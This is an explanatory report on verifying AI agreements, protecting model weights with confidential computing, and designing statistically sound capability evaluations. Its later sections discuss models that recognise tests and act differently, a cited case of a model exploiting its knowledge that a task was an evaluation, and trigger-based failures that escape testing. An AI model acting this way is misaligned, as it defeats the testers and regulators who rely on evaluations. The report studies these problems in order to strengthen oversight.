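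| Make chips more secure | Develop open designs that resist attack | Get chip companies to adopt them, even if they delay a product |
| Build computing clusters that both sides trust | Work out how to limit what information leaves | Choose a site, pay for it and guard it |
| Attack the system to find its weaknesses | Discover new attacks and defences | Recruit skilled attackers and make suppliers fix the flaws |

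Under this division, nine of the 14 challenges are mainly research. Four are mainly institutional: getting chip companies to adopt secure designs, building the trusted clusters, funding the work and running pilot programmes. The remaining one, testing by hired attackers, is both.

A laboratory might design a sensor with a grant of a few million dollars, but fitting one to every chip would require millions of sensors and access to each data centre. The sensor would partly replace inspectors who watch the chips, but its value would still depend on somebody installing it correctly and following up its alarms.

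Baker and colleagues found modest early research funding, with $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, announced in 2025. They also found most of the challenges on their list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. Kimpson's sensor experiment and the network-tap design are progress on two of those challenges.

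The list contains no challenges for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence, partly because its compilers used only unclassified information. Funders shouldn't take the gap to mean that these layers are finished. A whistleblower programme needs laws against retaliation, money for rewards and regular private contact between staff and inspectors. Governments could start on all three without waiting for laboratory research.

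### When the rule covers research itself

A limit on training may not hold back AI for long if developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. Some proposed agreements would therefore also restrict AI research. Scher examines 28 ways to verify compliance with such restrictions but does not decide what research to ban.

Research on AI techniques is much harder to observe than a large training run. Scher cites a study which found that developers worked out about half the techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites can reliably find a data centre only if it is more than a thousand times that size. No known method would let inspectors find every group of eight chips in the world.

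They do have two advantages. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which makes interviews and whistleblowing more practical. And many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips. A group that secretly developed a forbidden technique would want to use it on a big cluster, and most of those would be monitored. Inspectors could review the training code there for new methods. AI systems could do much of the reading and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets.

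The first advantage shrinks as AI systems do more of the research. A state could then replace a team of scientists with copies of a model, which can't be interviewed and don't usually act as whistleblowers. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems doing the research.

A ban could still reduce research without catching everyone, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The estimate also doesn't show who would do the remaining research, which matters most to a rival government. Unlike a few hobbyists, a well-funded secret state project could determine whether the agreement survives.

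### Choosing the rule and admitting inspectors

A monitor can check compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ operations, but governments have to decide whether that is the right limit. Dangerous models may be legal if it is too high, and inspectors must watch many harmless users if it is too low. Researchers can estimate how much computing power a dangerous ability requires, but they will have to keep revising the estimate as training becomes more efficient. A developer can also improve a finished model with little computing power, or train a smaller one to imitate it, so the rule has to specify whether that work counts toward the limit.

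Governments may also refuse monitoring because they fear it would expose secrets. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and warns that better tools for analysing the evidence could increase this fear, since they can reveal more about everything the monitors collect. A country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead also has little reason to give its rival advance warning, even if the monitors protect its secrets well.

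Inspectors also need permission to enter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the second member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. A legal right to inspect may do little if governments think using it would cause a diplomatic crisis. Routine access is easier to maintain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Countries can prepare for something similar now by keeping AI data centres away from military equipment, as Harack recommends, so that a later inspection exposes fewer secrets.

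In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, but only where both governments already want a rule.

### Answering a violation

Most evidence will be ambiguous. If a power sensor flags an hour of unfamiliar work, the cause may be secret training, new software or a faulty probe. Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity, in which inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks of one area, ask for a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. Better sensors would let inspectors settle more cases at the first stage. But governments need to agree beforehand what evidence justifies each stage, because a company or state under suspicion will dispute any rule written afterwards.

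They also need to decide who is responsible for a violation. A customer may have misled the cloud company, or the company and its government may have helped the customer. One solution is to require the company and the host government to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report counts against them. This gives them a reason to look for violations, though someone must judge what they could reasonably have noticed.

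Responses to serious violations could include sanctions, export controls, cutting off the benefits of the agreement and even an attack on the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse these responses, who would run the monitoring system or who would settle disputes. They call these a separate line of research. Scholars can compare the options, but states have to accept one and carry it out.

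### Who holds the keys

Whoever can refuse to license a chip can shut down the companies and public services that depend on it. Many countries would reject a system that gave this power to the United States alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has no comparable power to switch off a reactor.

A licence could require digital signatures from several governments. The number of signatures matters, and so does what happens when they can't agree. Suppose that five governments share control:

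- If chips need all five signatures to keep running, any one government can stop everybody's chips.
- If they need three, any three governments can stop the chips of the other two.
- If chips run by default and all five must agree to stop them, a violator can veto its own punishment.

Cryptography can in principle support each arrangement, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Engineers also have to decide what a chip does if a government doesn't answer. Choosing between the arrangements means deciding who may coerce whom, which can't be settled by technical results.

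Baker and colleagues offer a milder option, in which the inspected country issues its own licences and the inspectors only watch. The inspectors would learn if somebody licensed more chips than the country had declared, but they couldn't switch any off. This option lacks automatic enforcement, but more states might accept it. It seems the better starting point for rival states, which would probably refuse to let foreigners switch off their chips.

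Verification can also become surveillance. To detect forbidden research, software might have to read people's conversations with AI systems or record what scientists do on their work computers. An oppressive government could use the same tools against its critics. Established AI companies could also press for rules that make it expensive for smaller rivals to get chips.

Researchers disagree about whether lie detection is too risky to develop. Scher lists research on it as a candidate mechanism, since a reliable test would make interviews far more useful. Baker and colleagues refuse to recommend developing it because it could be abused. Their caution seems right, because a government could use a reliable lie detector on anyone, and no AI treaty could limit its use to AI researchers.

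The best way to protect ordinary chip users from monitoring is to monitor only very large projects. Rules that cover only projects running thousands of chips for months do not affect universities, small companies or private users. This protection weakens as training becomes more efficient and the size threshold for monitoring falls. A rule that covered experiments on eight chips would give inspectors authority over many ordinary laboratories, and most of the people they monitored would be doing nothing wrong.

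## Protecting model weights with confidential computing

The hardware that could show an inspector what a chip has run can also help protect a model's weights from theft. The weights link in the invented plan might be written as this claim: "Until the end of 2029, nobody outside the company, including the best-funded state intelligence service, obtains a usable copy of its most capable model."

Encrypting the weights in storage and on the network is routine, but a chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. An ordinary server therefore decrypts them into its memory, where anyone who controls the machine can read them. Some methods compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they are not yet practical for large AI models.

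Confidential computing can avoid this problem by running a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner cannot read and that can prove what it is running. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that the operating system never has, and turns off the debugging tools that would let an outsider watch the program.

### From start-up to an answer

Suppose a developer rents servers from a cloud company and doesn't want that company to see the weights. The design by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic sets out principles and does not describe what Anthropic runs. It broadly matches the procedure in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. Put together, they work like this:

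1. The developer encrypts the weights, stores the encrypted copy with the cloud company and puts the decryption key on a key server.
2. When the rented machine starts, its hardware measures the software, which means that it computes a hash of each part. The GPU measures its own firmware.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, here a signed report of their measurements.
4. The protected area creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one to the key server along with the reports.
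5. The key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It can pass the GPU's report to a checking service that Nvidia runs.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key so that only the protected area can open it, and sends it over.
7. The machine loads the encrypted weights and decrypts them only in protected memory.
8. The customer's software encrypts a question that only the protected area can read. The answer leaves the area encrypted for that customer.

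The first seven steps happen when the service starts, so attestation adds no delay to individual questions. If an attacker changes one line of the approved program, the hash changes and the key server does not release the key. But attestation cannot detect a flaw that was already in the program when the developer approved it, because the program's hash still matches the approved one.

Step 8 protects the customer's data, while the other steps protect the developer's weights. A company can have one protection without the other. NVIDIA describes how Apple uses the technology on Google's cloud to keep users' conversations private. The same hardware could also let outside testers examine a model without receiving its weights.

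### Who can release the key

The simplest place to keep the key is the cloud company's own key server, which may already be able to check attestations. But anyone who can edit the server's access rules can give themselves the key, and then the protected area no longer protects the weights. This could be a thief who has taken over the developer's administrator account, or someone inside the cloud company.

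If the developer runs its own key server, the cloud company can no longer change the rules. But the developer then has to build a secure server and write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in that code could cause the server to accept a fake protected area.

The third option is to run the key server inside a protected area, so that the key never exists anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 guidance as requiring this for the models that most need protection. This setup is awkward to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage, so a restart can erase the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

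### What the protection costs

Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that confidential computing modestly reduced output on Nvidia's H100, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that it made users wait noticeably longer for answers. For newer chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran identical jobs on one machine with the protection on and off. Nvidia published its own tests in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

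| Source | Chip | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Answering questions | 4–8% less output |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | Answering questions | 21–30% longer waits |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Answering questions, 14 settings | 1–7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering questions, well-configured software | 1–3% less output |
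| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering questions, standard software | 30–40% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training, two typical runs | 11–13% more time |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training with less precise numbers | 24% more time |

Most of the gap between 1 and 40 per cent comes from software. Every instruction the processor sends to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test program that sent 181 instructions for each step of an answer, the protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step once and let the GPU replay it, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

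A second performance loss occurs when several GPUs share a model, because they have to encrypt the data they send one another. Better software can't remove this loss, but it shrinks as answers get longer. In one set of runs on eight GPUs, it fell from about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Nvidia sells the chips, so both have an interest in reporting small performance losses. Nvidia advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings reached that, and the average loss was close to 4 per cent. Asad and Grunseid's results are more persuasive because they changed only the protection between runs and also published the configurations that performed badly. If protection reduced performance by 3 per cent, a developer with 100,000 chips answering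 questions would lose the output of 3,000 of them, which is expensive but hardly a reason to leave the weights unprotected.

The slowdown in training is harder to judge. A penalty of 11 to 13 per cent would stretch a 90-day run to about 100 days, but it was measured on only eight GPUs in one machine, and a frontier training run connects thousands. On the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, the protection blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data has to take a slower path through the CPU. They did not measure how much this slows training.

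Nvidia is extending confidential computing to larger systems. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every internal connection in a rack of chips, VentureBeat reports. In October 2026 the company launched a version for frontier developers that rent whole servers from other firms, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The AI developer Cohere plans to build it into its own service.

### Which thefts it prevents

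| Route | Effect of confidential computing | What still has to stop the thief |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud administrator reads the machine's memory | Closes | A key server the administrator can't control |
| An attacker takes over the host system | Closes for the most part | Finding and fixing flaws in the protected program and the hardware |
| An insider approves software that leaks the weights | Leaves open | Review by a second person |
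| Somebody tampers with parts or code in the supply chain | Narrows | Inspection of suppliers, parts and source code |
| A state gets physical access to the machine | Narrows | Guards, locked rooms and tamper-resistant chips |
| A customer copies the model through its outputs | Leaves open | Limits on use and checks on customers |
| A thief finds an unprotected copy | Leaves open | Protection during training, and control of backups |

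Confidential computing is a substitute for overseeing cloud administrators. Without it, a developer would need to know who works at the cloud company and what they do there, which few cloud companies would allow. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* states that the technology "minimizes who must be trusted".

Confidential computing complements software review. The key server releases the key to any program on the approved list, so the protection depends on how well people maintain that list. They must also remove old versions found to have flaws. Otherwise an attacker could run an outdated version, which would still pass the check, and exploit its flaw to steal the weights.

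Tools can help detect tampering that happens while engineers turn source code into a finished program. In a reproducible build, the same source code always produces exactly the same program. The developer, the cloud company and an outside auditor can each build it and compare hashes, so if a thief corrupts the build on one party's computers, that party's hash won't match the others. The comparison would miss a flaw in the source code, or malicious code in a tool that all three use.

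Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated protections of this kind, so these protections would at best delay a state that can get into the building. Forging attestations would also undermine location checks and records of chip use, which can rely on the same signing keys.

A rival can copy a model through its outputs, without a break-in, by asking it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. These questions look like ordinary use. Confidential computing may even make such copying harder to notice, because a developer that has promised it cannot read customers' questions has to run its checks for misuse inside the protected area as well.

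The last route is easy to overlook because the thief doesn't have to attack the protected machine. A thief may find unencrypted weights on the computers that trained the model or in a forgotten backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying every unencrypted copy or training the model in a protected area. A thief may also take the encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail.

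*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cruder safeguard that covers several of these routes, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. The limit would still work if everything else failed. If the weights fill one terabyte and the connection carries one megabit a second, copying them out takes about three months, which gives guards and monitoring software time to notice. This suits a model that a company uses internally, but not one with millions of customers, because that model's ordinary outputs are large enough to hide the weights.

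### The five security levels

People who work on this problem mostly describe progress with a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level names the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take an easy opportunity |
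| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts who spend years on the theft, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything publicly known. For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, and asks for hardware that resists physical attack, keys that never leave the protected area, and code audited and signed in advance. Nvidia's current chips don't meet the first condition.

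Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had applied the security measures of its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4. These were aimed mainly at attackers without state backing, such as criminal groups. Under the company's policy at the time, the standard did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, so it fell short of SL4.

The main effort to reach SL5 is a task force of AI companies, data-centre operators and security specialists, which wants American laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 when they need it. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) gave a timetable of three years. The first draft of the standard, from March 2026, gives 2028 or 2029, and adds that a laboratory should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft lists OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer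 as contributors, though being listed does not mean they endorse it. The leading laboratories were presumably well short of SL5 this spring, since the draft treats it as something to build over the next few years and calls some of its requirements major departures from current practice.

The draft covers only what takes longest to prepare. Weights would be stored on a network with no outside connection, in windowless rooms shielded to contain the equipment's radio emissions. Chips would also need features that current products lack. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the GPU relies on the CPU to keep its memory private, so a flaw in the CPU can expose the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't require trusting the CPU.

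Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several approved operations into one that leaks data. Ascend-CC addresses this by having the chip attest to the order of its tasks. A laboratory could instead run only larger blocks of code that have been verified in combination. This would require no help from the chip company but would complicate the laboratory's own software.

These are research problems that more guards would not solve, but research alone does not put a feature into a chip. Thiergart and colleagues stress that laboratories have to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, because such features cannot be added afterwards. A laboratory that wants a new feature in a 2029 chip may have to request it before researchers have finished testing it.

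### Vetting the people who are left

Confidential computing helps most with vetting, by reducing the number of people who need it. Suppose that 2,000 employees of a developer and its cloud company could copy the weights from an ordinary system, and that a foreign intelligence service has a 1 per cent chance of recruiting each of them, independently of the others. The service would almost certainly recruit at least one. If only 30 people approve software or control keys, the chance falls to 26 per cent. If releasing the weights requires two of those 30 people, the service has to recruit two, and the chance is under 4 per cent.

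The numbers are invented, and assuming independence favors the defender, because a spy who has recruited one employee may learn from that person who else is in debt or angry with the company. The spy's service can also concentrate all its effort on the 30 people once it knows who they are. The developer cannot vet the engineers at Nvidia and Intel who design the protections, and the calculation leaves them out. Still, a company can check 30 people far more thoroughly than 2,000.

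How thoroughly a company can vet its staff depends on the law. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five tiers, with basic checks for the lowest and interviews with the employee and several references for the highest. Everyone would fill in a form modelled on the one for American government security clearances, and the company would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. But a company can use only the records that private employers may lawfully see, and a better enclave would not give it access to government files. The draft leaves open whether such vetting could ever be enough for SL5, or whether the government would have to take part through classified contracts or new legal powers.

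### Guards and warnings

Confidential computing reduces the work of guarding the building much less. The draft asks for two cleared people to be present at all times in the rooms that hold the weights, and for constant escorts for everyone without clearance, including suppliers' repair staff. It also asks for a response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the company stores its secrets. Tamper-resistant chips would let a developer relax some of these measures, since a thief who reached the machine would gain less, but they would not stop a saboteur from destroying the machine. NVIDIA also acknowledges that whoever runs the infrastructure can still shut down a protected program.

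Intelligence services may know that a foreign agency is preparing to attack a particular company or has discovered a flaw in a certain chip. The company has no lawful way to learn this by itself, and no tool on its own computers will reveal it. IFP, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, which would bring the government in much earlier than a company acting alone could. Attestation makes a warning more useful, because a developer that hears of a flaw in one firmware version can remove that version from the approved list, and machines running it will no longer receive the key.

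### Slower work

Managers who adopt confidential computing have to accept that it slows down both machines and staff. Research has reduced the slowdown for machines to a few per cent when a model is answering questions. The slowdown for staff is larger, and better chips do little to reduce it.

The draft bans writing and running code interactively in the area that holds the weights, and someone has to test and sign each program before it runs there. A researcher who used to try ten small changes in an afternoon might have to submit them together and wait until the next day. The protection on Nvidia's chips also disables the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could reveal secrets. The draft currently requires large transfers between sites to travel on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

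Restricting access to the weights would also hinder safety research. The draft lists interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, among the tasks that need direct access to the weights, so researchers looking for signs of misalignment would work under the same restrictions. A plan that depends on both alignment and secure weights has to give these researchers more time or tools that let them study a model without handling its weights.

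The draft proposes limiting the damage by keeping most experiments outside the strictest area, in confined environments where people and AI systems can run code that nobody has fully reviewed. Automated testing and signing could shorten the wait further. The company's managers must decide how much of the remaining delay is acceptable, which will be harder if a rival has no such rules. They also have to make part of that decision early, because the company can switch to SL5 within six months only if it has already built the rooms, ordered the right chips and vetted the staff. That means spending the money years before anyone can be sure that the model will need SL5.

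## Making an evaluation precise enough to write into a rule

Before a company pays for SL5 or a government forbids a release, someone has to find out what the model can do. Suppose a rule forbids a model from giving serious help with a biological weapon. Two honest testers could disagree about the same model because one thinks a correct textbook explanation is serious help and the other thinks only a workable plan is. A court would struggle to settle this because nobody has defined what counts as a violation.

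An enforceable version has to specify six things. The wording and numbers below are invented.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The quantity measured | The share of attempts in which a tester using the model completes a task, as judged by experts who do not know which model the tester used |
| The tasks | 300 different tasks, picked at random from a secret pool, that represent steps where novices with only a search engine usually fail |
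| Tools and effort | Ten hours per attempt for a trained tester, with internet access, any prompts, and the safeguards that the released model will have |
| The threshold | 1 per cent of attempts |
| The permitted error | At most a 5 per cent chance that a model at or above the threshold passes |
| Repeat tests | The regulator or an approved laboratory may repeat the test once, with new tasks from the pool |

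### What counts as help

What an evaluation measures can decide its result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The two experiments used many of the same models, so a rule based on answers on a screen and a rule based on laboratory work could have led to opposite verdicts on those models.

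A third option is to grade plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Most of them worked at Amazon at the time of the study, and they were testing a model that nobody had yet released. They turned "serious help" into a rule with these parts:

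- For biology, a novice is someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the subject.
- The plan must aim at 100 or more casualties.
- The comparison is with people who have an ordinary search engine.
- Experts grade the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.
- The model's help counts as material if it improves some grade by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. This must hold both for people who start with the model and for people who use it to revise an existing plan.

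A test with 527 participants showed that the model gave material help only with radiological weapons. The developers then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test it fell below the threshold. With a vague rule, they would not have known what to fix or when to stop.

The significance test is the weak point because it can confirm help but is poorly suited to ruling it out. A small trial seldom produces a significant difference, so a developer could improve its chance of passing by recruiting fewer people. Small trials are already part of release decisions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and treats it as only one piece of evidence. That is fair, but a rule would need more evidence than this.

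A better rule would let a model pass only if the whole plausible range of its effect lies below the threshold. Under that rule, the laboratory trial would have been largely inconclusive. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI ran from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate, so the models might have more than doubled a novice's chances. The trial was underpowered because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 730 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that a harmless model does not double a 6.6 per cent success rate.

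The trial was also slow. METR (2026), a research organisation with a member on the trial's team, noted that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and put its cost at $1.9 million. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests used for each release still predict what people can do. This works if the developer can tighten safeguards later, but not if anyone can download the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The invented rule uses attempts at tasks because testers can finish them before a release, but it would need occasional laboratory trials to show that the tasks are still the right ones.

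### How a test can mislead

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) adds that evidence has to support the particular claim and use. A test that is valid for comparing two models may be invalid for deciding whether either is safe to release.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and advised other developers to do the same. The test consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, and a program checks each answer. OpenAI had created this version of the test itself, with three experts reviewing each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently.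 The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one case, the checking program required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so it rejected correct answers that used another name.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole test. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Scores were also inflated because all the frontier models that OpenAI checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Whether a model met a legal threshold of 85 per cent would therefore have depended largely on how much of the test it had memorised.

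OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. It then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken as well, and withdrew the recommendation. A law that named either test would soon have been out of date. A safer law would define the ability being tested and let a regulator replace the test.

A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes failed when researchers repeated a fixed prompt, and that three or fewer tries underestimated the failure rate. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, a single try misses it 90 per cent of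 the time, and three tries miss it 73 per cent of the time.

Results also depend on who does the grading. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, while software engineers found 34.1 per cent. If a rule had rejected any test with more than 30 per cent broken tasks, the choice of reviewers would have decided whether SWE-Bench Pro was rejected. Gupta and colleagues brought in another expert when two grades differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. Adding graders won't help if they are judging different things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes between whether an AI agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy and whether it was right to commit to an action. It criticises earlier work for treating scores for the three as interchangeable.

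Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not drawing out the models' full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose problems. A criminal with more patience or skill could get more help than either study measured.

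This is why the rule has to specify hours, tools and training, and whether the safeguards are on. Testing with safeguards on makes sense for a model that people can reach only through the company's servers. If the weights will be public, testers should be allowed to remove the safeguards and train the model further, because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

Resistance to gaming means that neither a developer nor a model can get a better result without meeting the rule's aim. A developer can game a test by training on its tasks, which is a good reason to keep the pool secret. A model can also game a test without the developer's help. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, as a case in which a model exploited its knowledge that the task was an evaluation. Secret tasks would prevent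 a model from memorising answers but not from noticing that it was taking a test.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

For 50 attempts, *p* is 5.8 per cent, so a tester who sees no successes can say only that the true rate is probably below about 6 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of *p*, called the rule of three.

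| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

Under the invented rule, a tester needs about 300 attempts, all unsuccessful, to show a success rate below 1 per cent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure, 299. If the rule allows one success, the tester needs 473 attempts for the same confidence.

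The larger test is fairer to developers. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of what the rule allows, would still fail the 299-attempt test 26 per cent of the time, but would fail the 473-attempt test only 8 per cent of the time. A legislature that sets only the chance of passing a dangerous model may not notice how many acceptable ones it is blocking.

Repeat tests need a limit for the opposite reason. A model with a rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-attempt test. If its developer could run ten independent tests and submit the best result, the chance would rise to 40 per cent.

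These figures assume independent attempts, which are hard to arrange. Suppose the tester uses only 30 different tasks and runs each one ten times. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, repeating the task adds no information, so 300 clean attempts provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The upper bound is then 9.5 per cent. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is 5.3 per cent. The rule therefore requires 300 different tasks, and even these provide less evidence if they all rely on the same few ideas.

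A flaw that affects every attempt is worse, because more attempts don't correct it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a fault in the scoring program makes it miss every success. A model at the threshold then passes 10 per cent of the time because of the fault, and another 4.5 per cent of the time by luck when the program works. The real error is 14.5 per cent, almost three times what the rule permits. With a million attempts it would still be 10 per cent. The tester should then spend money on checking the scoring program, for example by giving it answers known to be correct.

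Better testers can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Kaur compares the evidence from a clean result under two procedures. The first is a skilled attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. The second is a fixed list of prompts that gets a harmful response from a dangerous model once in 1,000 tries and from an acceptable one once in 2,000. One failed skilled attack gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from the list. But an attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model gives no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

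Kaur finds that current public tests are adequate for frequent harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. If the harm rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response change the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that is unsafe only when a prompt contains an unusual trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of including it at least once.

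*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes altering a model to make a rare failure common, measuring how often it occurs in the altered model, and using that to estimate the rate in the original. If such methods prove accurate, a regulator could set lower failure-rate thresholds without requiring millions of attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

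If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, every attempt shares the same flaw. Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to classify them. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out this ability.

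The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Developers have released stronger models since then, so today's best models probably recognise tests more often.

The study asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so it shows that they can recognise tests but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The result also depends on the models having answered honestly. Public records may differ from a company's real traffic, and the scores depended partly on which model had written the records from real use. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this.

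Other evidence suggests that recognising a test does affect a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to this recognition. A model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

A rule can require testers to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and to report this with the main result, as Li and colleagues recommend. If a model can easily identify the tasks as tests, the regulator could demand more realistic ones. Making tasks more realistic is a research problem that repeating the old tasks would not solve.

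### The argument that tests cannot verify safety

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* takes the difficulty further. Its argument has three premises:

1. AI rules increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks something, such as hidden objectives or catastrophic abilities.
2. Behavioural tests record only what a model does during the test.
3. A model that hides a property during a test can leave the same record as a model that never had it.

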